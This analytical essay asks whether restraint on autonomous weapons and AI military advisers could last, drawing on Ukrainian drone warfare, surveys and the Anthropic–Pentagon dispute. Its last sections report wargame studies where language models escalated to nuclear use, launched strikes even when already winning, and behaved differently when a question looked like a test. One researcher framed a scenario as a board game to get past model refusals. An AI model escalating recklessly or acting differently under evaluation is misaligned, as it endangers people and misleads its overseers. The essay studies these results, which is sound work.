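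Fear of retaliation would be most useful against large-scale violations. A single autonomous attack is easy to deny, but an army that used thousands of drones to hunt soldiers would have to train crews and write instructions, and it would lose many drones where the enemy could collect them. Altmann adds that a swarm might split into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could control. The enemy could conclude that the army had adopted a new policy without proving that a machine chose the target in each attack.

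Threats to retaliate for gas attacks in the Second World War worked in a similar way, since governments prepared to answer major attacks and mostly did not respond to isolated incidents. But an army could expand its use of autonomous drones much more gradually than it could start a gas war, by installing new targeting software on more of its existing drones each week. The enemy might never see a clear moment to retaliate. Reciprocity is therefore more promising for peacetime encounters between ships or aircraft, where a dangerous approach is visible at once, than for a long war in which both sides already use drones every day.

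## Whether autonomous weapons are useful enough to defeat restraint

A limit that is hard to enforce can still last if armies gain little by breaking it. Blinding lasers added so little to rifles and missiles that armies could do without them whatever an enemy did. Judging autonomous weapons the same way means comparing them with the best weapon that leaves the choice of target to a person, which is often a piloted drone. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine and mainly concerns drones that steer themselves into a target somebody has already chosen. Much less is known about drones that choose their own targets.

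### Getting past the jammers

The pilot of a small attack drone finds a target on its video feed and steers the drone into it. If hills block the radio signal or an enemy jams it, the drone usually misses. Reuters reported from the Kharkiv region that jamming had become ubiquitous at the front. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, and said there was "absolutely no way" he could have done so without AI guidance.

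With such guidance, the pilot marks an object on the screen, and a computer on the drone follows it from one video frame to the next and steers towards it. The drone no longer needs the radio. One Ukrainian module, the TFL-1, takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. The most detailed figures on the results are in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*:

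| | Flown by hand | With autonomous navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Drones needed per target | 8 or 9 | 1 or 2 |
| Training | Extensive flight hours | 30 minutes to a day |

These figures come from a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in favourable results. The study counts a strike as precise enough if it lands within a "reasonable radius". It summarises the improvement as three to four times, which fits only the cautious end of its own ranges, because a rise from 15 to 75 per cent would be a fivefold improvement. Units may also have saved their few guided drones for easier targets or given them to better crews. The true gain could be much smaller and still be well worth having.

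Ukraine's purchases suggest that its army thinks AI guidance is useful. In 2024 the army began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones Ukraine built that year. The CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). Mykhailo Fedorov, who later became defence minister, said his ministry ultimately wanted machine vision and AI on "100%" of frontline drones (Resilience Media, *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*). The last two figures are aims and don't show how many such drones are flying.

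A drone can also get past jammers by trailing a thin optical fibre that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so it needs no radio. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems* (2026) lists 231 newly approved models of this kind, almost as many as the 238 new strike copters. The fibre can snag and limits how far the drone can fly, but the pilot stays in control until impact, so autonomy adds less at short range.

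### Speed, numbers and cost

Autonomy has the clearest advantage against missiles. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second that appears 6 kilometres from a ship arrives in 20 seconds. If five arrive together, the crew has four seconds to deal with each. A propeller-driven drone travelling at 50 metres per second and detected 10 kilometres away takes more than three minutes to arrive, which is enough time for a person to check what it is.

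Ukraine's defence ministry still prohibits fully autonomous operation, even for defence, and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. A photo caption in the article puts the success rate of AI-assisted interceptor drones at up to 95 per cent but gives no source. If that figure is roughly right, the human check hasn't stopped interceptors from working well.

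Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia and wants machines to do as much of the fighting as possible, which doesn't necessarily require autonomy. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of remote-controlled ground robots and drones and no infantry. Autonomy helps when an army runs short of operators. A pilot who needs 20 minutes for each flight can attack three times an hour, while a crew launching drones that fly themselves can send as many as it can load. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was flying in a group of about six, and Meduza reports that Russia launched such drones in waves. None of the drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, notes that conventional drone detectors may therefore give no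 early warning.

Guidance also pays for itself easily. Suppose a drone costs c and hits with probability p, and a guidance module costing m raises that probability to q. The average cost of a hit is c/p without the module and (c + m)/q with it, so the module saves money if

m < c(q/p − 1).

If the module raises the hit rate from 0.15 to 0.75, the midpoints of the CSIS ranges, it is worth buying at up to four times the price of the drone. If it only doubles the hit rate, it is worth buying at up to the price of the drone. The Insider reports that the Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone costs several hundred dollars, about as much as a small attack drone.

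### What choosing the target adds

An army could get most of these benefits even if a person had to pick each target. Letting the drone pick helps mainly when it loses its link to the pilot before the pilot has found anything to attack.

Let s be the share of flights in which the link lasts until the pilot has picked a target, and h the chance that the drone then hits it. Let a be the chance that a drone choosing its own target hits something worth hitting. Under the rule that the pilot must pick the target, a flight averages sh hits. Without the rule, it averages sh + (1 − s)a, so letting the drone choose when the link fails adds (1 − s)a hits per flight.

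Suppose h, the chance of a hit when the link lasts long enough, is 0.75, and a, the chance when the link fails and the drone chooses the target, is 0.3. If the link lasts long enough in 90 of every 100 flights, the army gets 67.5 hits without letting the drone choose, and letting it choose adds 3. If jamming cuts the link early in half of all flights, the army gets 37.5 hits without letting the drone choose, and letting it choose adds 15. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that the temptation to break the rule depends heavily on the enemy's jammers and grows as they improve.

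The best-known evidence about the usefulness of autonomous weapons comes from a single test. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry who owns a drone company, described a trial about two years earlier. UNITED24 Media adds that ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with instructions to attack whatever they found. The quadcopters had no video link, so people later sent other drones to inspect the result and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

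If that means three successful attacks out of ten, the drones' success rate was higher than CSIS's figure for hand-flown drones and much lower than its figure for guided ones. But ten drones are far too few to establish a rate, and the only evidence is the maker's account. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated it, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, though this may be because of the ministry's rules rather than a disappointing result.

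The software in the Zaporizhzhia drone was reportedly trained to find propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded short of its target. Other drones in the attack did not detonate.

The Russian and Ukrainian armies are still experimenting, however. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Fedorov said Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets on their own. Meduza reports that until this summer, armies had used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator had chosen the target. McAuliffe thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be operating on a battlefield within a few years (*Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, 2026).

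### What a commander gives up

Letting drones choose their own targets also has drawbacks, most obviously that they will attack the wrong things. CSIS lists sensors that fail in bad weather and software that loses fast-moving or camouflaged targets, although elsewhere in the same study it says AI can see through camouflage.

Even accurate targeting software will mark many civilians where few of the people present are soldiers. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of soldiers and mistakes 5 per cent of civilians for soldiers. In a village with 10 soldiers and 90 civilians, it will on average mark 9.5 soldiers and 4.5 civilians, so about a third of its targets are civilians. On a stretch of front with 99 soldiers and one civilian, it will hardly ever mark the civilian. But if half of those soldiers belong to the drone's own army, the software must also tell from the air which side each soldier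 is on.

Kokhanovskyy said of his drones that "everything it sees will be killed." An army using them has to keep its own patrols and medics out of the area until the last drone has landed or exploded. The army can't call off the attack if the enemy surrenders or the plan changes. It also loses the flight video, which can be useful even when a piloted drone misses.

The enemy can exploit the software too. Ukrainian experts who read the unencrypted software in the Zaporizhzhia drone learned which kinds of objects it was meant to attack. An army that knows this can hide those objects or build decoys. Ukrainian manufacturers encrypt their software partly for this reason.

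Autonomy does, however, protect against false satellite signals. Euromaidan Press (2026) describes long-range Ukrainian drones that navigate by comparing the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, points out that the method is old. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching camera images to stored ones in the 1980s.

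### Limits that would cost little

The gain from autonomy therefore varies widely from one use to another:

| Use | Best alternative that keeps a person in charge | Likely gain from autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down missiles | A crew approves each shot | Large, because the crew has only seconds |
| Finishing an attack after losing the link | A drone on an optical fibre | Large, especially at long range |
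| Searching for vehicles beyond radio range | A long-range drone with a relay or satellite link | Moderate, and larger where jamming is heavy |
| Choosing individual people to attack | A guided drone whose pilot picks the target | Probably small at present |
| Deciding to launch nuclear weapons | Leaders who wait and check the warning | Small if the weapons would survive a first strike |

The last row depends on the country's arsenal. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines at sea can wait for hours and still retaliate, so it gains almost nothing by letting a computer decide in seconds. A country whose few missiles sit in known silos might expect to gain more.

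Lamberth and Scharre argue that nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet most of the world has given up only chemical weapons because they are less valuable. They conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that "are not especially valuable". A ban on everything in the table would fail for that reason. A ban on only the last two rows would let armies keep the uses they value most, much as the ban on blinding lasers let them keep laser rangefinders and dazzlers.

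Of the two limits, the one on nuclear launch looks more durable, because the military gain from letting drones choose human targets could grow. In Ukraine, Fedorov wanted to empty the "kill zone", the strip along the front that drones dominate, of people and leave the fighting there to robots, razomua.media reports. If an army withdrew its own soldiers from such a strip, it could treat almost anyone who entered as an enemy. Its drones would then have no friendly troops to hit and few civilians to mistake for soldiers, and they would work much like a minefield. On a static front with heavy jamming, a ban on drones that target people would probably come under the same pressure as the mine ban did in Ukraine. The ban would be easier to keep in a war of movement among civilians, where letting drones choose human targets would endanger both civilians and the army's own troops.

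### Entrenchment in reverse

Factories and training built around jacketed bullets helped keep expanding bullets out of armies. Autonomy is now gaining the same kind of support. Ukrainian recruits can learn to use self-guiding drones within a day. Their instructors still teach manual flying, but if armies stop teaching it, a later ban would leave them with drones that few soldiers could fly well.

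Companies far from the front are also becoming involved. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British defence firms will be able to train AI models on Ukrainian battlefield data, inside a protected system that the data never leaves. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop development"; LB.ua, 2026) is an interview with the communications director of The Fourth Law, which makes AI for drones. He has a commercial interest in saying that development can't be stopped, but each new contract makes it more likely that he is right.

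The Ukrainian programme may no longer depend on Fedorov, who promoted it. After losing his post as defence minister, he told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that the strategy would continue without him, though he had an interest in saying so. But his plans had caused conflict inside the military command, according to razomua.media, so at least some senior officers were not yet committed to them.

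Most of what armies are adopting would remain legal under a narrow ban, but having those systems would make the ban easier to break. Ukraine's Khartia unit uses an American-designed drone, the Bumblebee, that can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua. An army with millions of self-guiding drones might need only new software to make them hunt people.

Countries give up less when they accept a rule before deploying a weapon widely, which is a reason to agree on rules early. When the United States gave up blinding lasers in 1995, it lost some prototypes and one contract for fifty more. The mine ban came after decades of use, and its members had to destroy tens of millions of mines and clear their land. But an early rule may not be stronger. The 1899 ban on gas shells was also early, and it collapsed in the First World War, whereas most members of the mine ban have kept it.

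It is too late for an early rule on drones that finish an attack alone, but one is still possible for drones that choose human targets, because armies seem to be testing these rather than relying on them. That chance may not last, because the expert group in Geneva will work until the end of 2028, and McAuliffe's thousands of autonomous drones may be flying by then.

### Would a ban bind only the scrupulous?

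Sceptics argue that law-abiding countries would obey a ban on autonomous weapons while their enemies ignored it. Fedorov called these weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and said countries that had them would be protected. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that "when facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible". On this view, a ban weakens the countries that obey it until they become desperate and break it too.

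How much a ban weakens a country that obeys it depends on what the ban covers and how often jamming cuts the link to its drones. Suppose a country obeys a rule against letting drones choose their targets while its enemy does not. In the example above, where the link usually lasts, the country scores 67.5 hits per hundred flights and its enemy 70.5. It can make up the difference by sending about 4 per cent more drones. Where jamming cuts half the links early, it needs 40 per cent more. Needing 4 per cent more is a small disadvantage to accept for keeping control of its own weapons, but needing 40 per cent more could lose it a battle. A ban limited to drones that target people would weaken the country less than either figure suggests, because it could still let its drones search for vehicles and guns.

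A country that joined such a ban would also be less at risk than a member of the mine convention, which has to destroy its mines. It would keep its guided drones and could change their software if the enemy's autonomous drones began to win battles. But this would also make the ban easier to leave.

The sceptics are right about broad bans. If CSIS's figures are roughly correct, an army that also gave up terminal guidance would need about five times as many drones to score the same number of hits, and Ukraine could not sustain that against a larger enemy.

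## Whether stigma would restrain autonomous weapons and AI decision-makers

Unlike fear of retaliation, stigma doesn't depend on catching a violator, and unlike low utility, it can restrain an army even when a weapon works. A commander who thought it shameful to let software choose whom to kill would refuse even if his enemy did it every day. But the stigma would matter only if many people shared it. Armed forces are also beginning to take advice from AI systems, and may one day let them make some decisions. Whether such a system would hold back after an enemy's violation would depend instead on how people had trained and instructed it.

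### The dignity argument

Many campaigners object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons never hit the wrong person. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who kills a person should at least recognise that a human life is at stake.
2. Software can match a shape to a category, but it can't recognise what a life is worth.
3. A person whom software selects and kills therefore dies as an object that fitted a description, even if he was a lawful target.

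In 2024 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warned that remote platforms can "dehumanize" people and reduce them "to data points" (Lushenko 2025, *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*).

The dignity argument faces the difficulty that older weapons are just as impersonal. A gun crew shelling a wood knows nothing about the individual soldiers in it. A person decides to fire the shell, just as a person decides to launch an autonomous drone. A defender of the argument can answer that the gunners chose the place and the moment, but that is a difference of degree. And if the drone killed fewer bystanders than the shell, respecting dignity in this sense would lead to more bystander deaths. The argument doesn't prove that every autonomous attack is wrong, but it expresses an unease that many people feel and that can grow into stigma.

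### A stigma without a visible wound

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots took the bans on mines and blinding lasers as its models. Human Rights Watch, which helped to found it, had exposed the American laser programmes in 1995. In both earlier campaigns, people could picture the injury. Opponents of mines could show photographs of children who had lost their legs. Opponents of lasers had few victims to show, so the ICRC put soldiers blinded by gas on the cover of its brochure.

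Autonomous weapons do not cause a distinctive kind of injury, so photographs of the victims in Zaporizhzhia could not have shown that nobody was steering the drone. Investigators had to infer that from the wreckage.

But people also condemn ways of fighting that leave ordinary wounds, such as shooting prisoners or attacking under a flag of truce. Accusations of using "dum-dum" bullets disgraced armies even though lawful tumbling bullets wounded just as badly, and "killer robot" could become a similar label. Allison and colleagues found that Americans judge a strike partly by the type of weapon, whatever the expected death toll. However, a label does less harm when the accused can plausibly reject it. A government accused of using killer robots can say that a person chose the target, and the public will seldom be able to check.

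### How firm is public opposition?

The Martens Clause, adopted at the Hague conference of 1899, appeals to the public conscience in cases that treaties don't cover. Campaigners cite it against autonomous weapons, which makes opinion surveys part of the legal argument.

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that 55 per cent opposed the weapons and 53 per cent supported the new campaign for a ban. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter 2013) adds that opposition was highest among active-duty troops. But only about one American adult in 200 is on active duty, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include about five of them. The survey is therefore poor evidence of soldiers' views, and even poorer evidence of the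 views of the officers who would make the decisions.

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, argued that such questions fail to separate opposition to autonomous weapons from opposition to weapons in general (Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, 2016). His study, *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016), gave Americans different information about the circumstances in two experiments. They were more willing to support developing autonomous weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to support using them when told that this would protect American troops.

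A more recent Gallup survey had similar results. It found that 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39 per cent favoured it, but 53 per cent favoured it if other nations developed them first. Such opposition would be unlikely to survive a defection. It resembles the views of the American soldiers in Hawaii in 1944, most of whom would have used gas only in retaliation. However, developing a weapon is a smaller step than using it, and some people who would support developing these weapons after other nations did might still object to a first attack with them.

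*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest recent survey, which covered 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China, Germany, Finland and Taiwan. In January 2026, respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The last use had the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the seven-point scale, only in Britain (3.89). The question described a defensive system, so an offensive one would probably have scored lower.

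In a survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less likely to accept the autonomous system they were asked about, but their objection hardly affected their support for military AI in general. Believing that AI benefits society was linked to accepting the system about four times as strongly as the moral objection was linked to rejecting it. People who saw AI as risky were, if anything, slightly more supportive, and Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may think their country needs AI because rivals will have it. The survey can't test that explanation, and it didn't cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons.

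Two experiments tested why people oppose autonomous weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?* examined three concerns among Americans: accidents, unclear responsibility, and the indignity of automated killing. Beliefs about how often the weapons make mistakes clearly mattered, but there was only limited evidence that dignity did. In Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting errors had similar effects on people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. The lack of difference is mildly encouraging for a stigma, because racist contempt for the Japanese seems to have made gas more acceptable to Americans in the 1940s. But if people mainly fear mistakes, their opposition should fade as the weapons become more accurate.

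### Can a company refuse?

A stigma could also restrain armies through their suppliers, if engineers were ashamed to build the weapons. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses military records to describe the close relationships that the armed forces had by September 2026 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

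Anthropic's refusal to lift its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance is the most important recent case. The Pentagon demanded to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. Emails released by a court show that the two sides were arguing about these limits, not access to the models (Constantin, *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, 2026).

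The Pentagon's demand is defensible because voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but can't remove a supplier's directors. Letting a company decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe is also defensible. Public opinion seems to have been closer to Anthropic's position on weapons. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), a February poll of 1,976 American adults for a technology think tank, reported demand for human control of AI among supporters of both parties.

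Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. That label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments, according to Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026), so the Pentagon was in effect stigmatizing Anthropic's refusal.

The courts have disagreed about the label. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California ruled it unlawful, calling it "arbitrary and capricious" and retaliation for protected speech (Isenberg, *Anthropic Beat the Pentagon in Court*, 2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in a separate case, finding "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). In October, 17 former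 officials asked the appeals court to reconsider, warning that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026).

Meanwhile, the Pentagon had found other suppliers. Its technology chief said in September that 90 per cent of its classified AI work had left Anthropic (Constantin, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026). The rest was due to move by October, and officials were also introducing models tuned for military use, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). In February, OpenAI had announced an agreement for classified work and said the terms kept humans responsible for the use of force.

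Whether Anthropic's refusal worked depends on its goal. The refusal kept Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, but because rivals were willing to work with the Pentagon, it was much less likely to stop the American armed forces from building such weapons with AI. The shift of classified work to other companies doesn't show that any of them has supplied a model for an autonomous weapon.

The refusal was also a weak test of stigma, because Amodei objected to unreliable AI and not to autonomous weapons in principle. A boycott by the largest AI companies would not stop small attack drones from choosing targets, since a cheap computer like the one in the Zaporizhzhia drone is enough for that. Stigma would have to deter hundreds of small manufacturers, including Ukrainian ones whose engineers believe they are saving their country.

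### Language models in simulated crises

Unlike the software in such a drone, a language model that advises a headquarters might weigh whether to retaliate, because officers could ask it how to respond to an enemy's violation. Researchers have begun to test such models in imaginary crises.

In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) let off-the-shelf language models run invented nations in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

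In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied longer crises. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

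The AI models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies that figure to threats, but the study's paper also gives it for actual use. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

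Only one game, which GPT-5.2 played against itself, had no nuclear use, and neither side went beyond nuclear threats in its 40 turns. Because neither side defected, the game did not test whether that restraint would survive a defection. In the other games, players de-escalated after only 25 per cent of their opponents' nuclear moves, including threats, and after 18 per cent of moves at the level of tactical use. The remaining 82 per cent of responses were not all retaliation in kind, since they include cases where a player stayed at its previous level. But the games offer little sign of a taboo that survived the enemy's first use.

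Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues found much less nuclear use in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). They gave eight models written scenarios with fixed options and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, but chose to use them in less than 2 per cent.

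Part of the gap arises because a model has to choose many times in each game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two choices per turn. If every choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in about 48 per cent of games (1 − 0.98³²). The rest probably comes from the games themselves, in which each player had an opponent to beat and could see when it was losing.

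A third experiment removed the fear of retaliation altogether. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not strike back. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win, and it mentioned neither civilians nor ethics. The table gives the percentage of 30 English-language runs in which each model launched a nuclear attack:

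| Model | Losing badly | Evenly matched | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 33 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 | 88 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 83 | 100 |

The last column is the most informative, because the country would have won anyway. A strong taboo should have kept every figure in it near zero, but only two of the nine models came close.

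### What the simulations can show

GPT-5.2 took part in all three recent experiments. It launched in every English run of Touchent's game, chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' experiment, and never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's games. The model can therefore look restrained or reckless depending on the set-up, so restraint in one test is weak evidence of how it would behave in another.

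A model can give different advice when asked the same question again. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Advice also varied by the country being advised. Nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, and an officer who asked only once would see neither kind of variation.

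Simulations are weaker evidence of what deployed systems would do, because those systems have their own instructions, documents and tools, and people read their advice before acting on it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear decisions. Touchent also presented his scenario as a board game, because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model may behave differently in a game than in a real crisis, just as a person who bluffs at poker may be honest elsewhere. It may also answer differently when a question looks like a test, a problem that *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) addresses. Panda and Reddie, in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), write that experiments like Payne's have produced alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty"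 AI.

None of these experiments was designed to test whether restraint survives a defection. A researcher could test this by telling a model that the country it is advising had promised not to use gas, randomly varying whether the enemy had just used it, and comparing the advice. Asking military officers the same question would show whether the model was more or less restrained than the people it would advise.

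### A taboo, an order or a promise?

People can build a limit into an AI system in several ways, and each has a different human counterpart:

| Limit | Closest human counterpart | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A tendency that comes from training | Taboo | The developer, or anyone able to retrain the model |
| An instruction in the system's prompt | Order | Whoever configures the system |
| A lock that needs an operator's confirmation | Safety catch | The owner, with new software |
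| A supplier's terms of use | Promise to a customer | A government that changes supplier |

Training comes closest to producing a taboo, because it affects a model's answers even when nobody mentions a rule. In one of Touchent's scenarios, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 English runs in which its reasoning contained moral terms, and in 11 of the 17 in which it did not. But this tendency was fragile, since Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of runs when the scenario's prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. Payne concludes that training probably gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation instead of an absolute prohibition. The model used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline, and in every game in which a deadline made defeat look certain.

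Fear of disgrace among colleagues who share a taboo also discourages officers from breaking it. A model has no career or reputation to lose, and its developer can change its tendencies without persuading anyone. Armed forces can get versions adapted to their needs, such as the models tuned for military use that the Pentagon is introducing.

Written instructions can have a large effect on how much a model escalates. Adl and Williams, in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), had eight models act out a crisis over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed international law and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination brought escalation almost back to its baseline rate. An army could give its systems similar reminders, but it could also easily delete them.

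A software lock looks more like an unconditional promise, because it works the same way whatever the enemy does and isn't affected by anger. After an accident like the mistaken bombing of London in 1940, a lock that only a cabinet could lift might give a government time to find out what happened. But a promise is made to somebody who can object when it is broken, whereas an army could remove a lock overnight without telling anyone. Members of the mine convention must give six months' notice before they leave.

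An army would also have a reason to retrain or replace an AI adviser that recommended restraint. In Payne's games without a deadline, opposing models came to predict GPT-5.2's restraint and exploited it, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of those games against other models. An army that kept losing ground while its adviser recommended restraint would probably make the change. It could do so quickly, since the Pentagon took only months to move most of its classified work to new suppliers.
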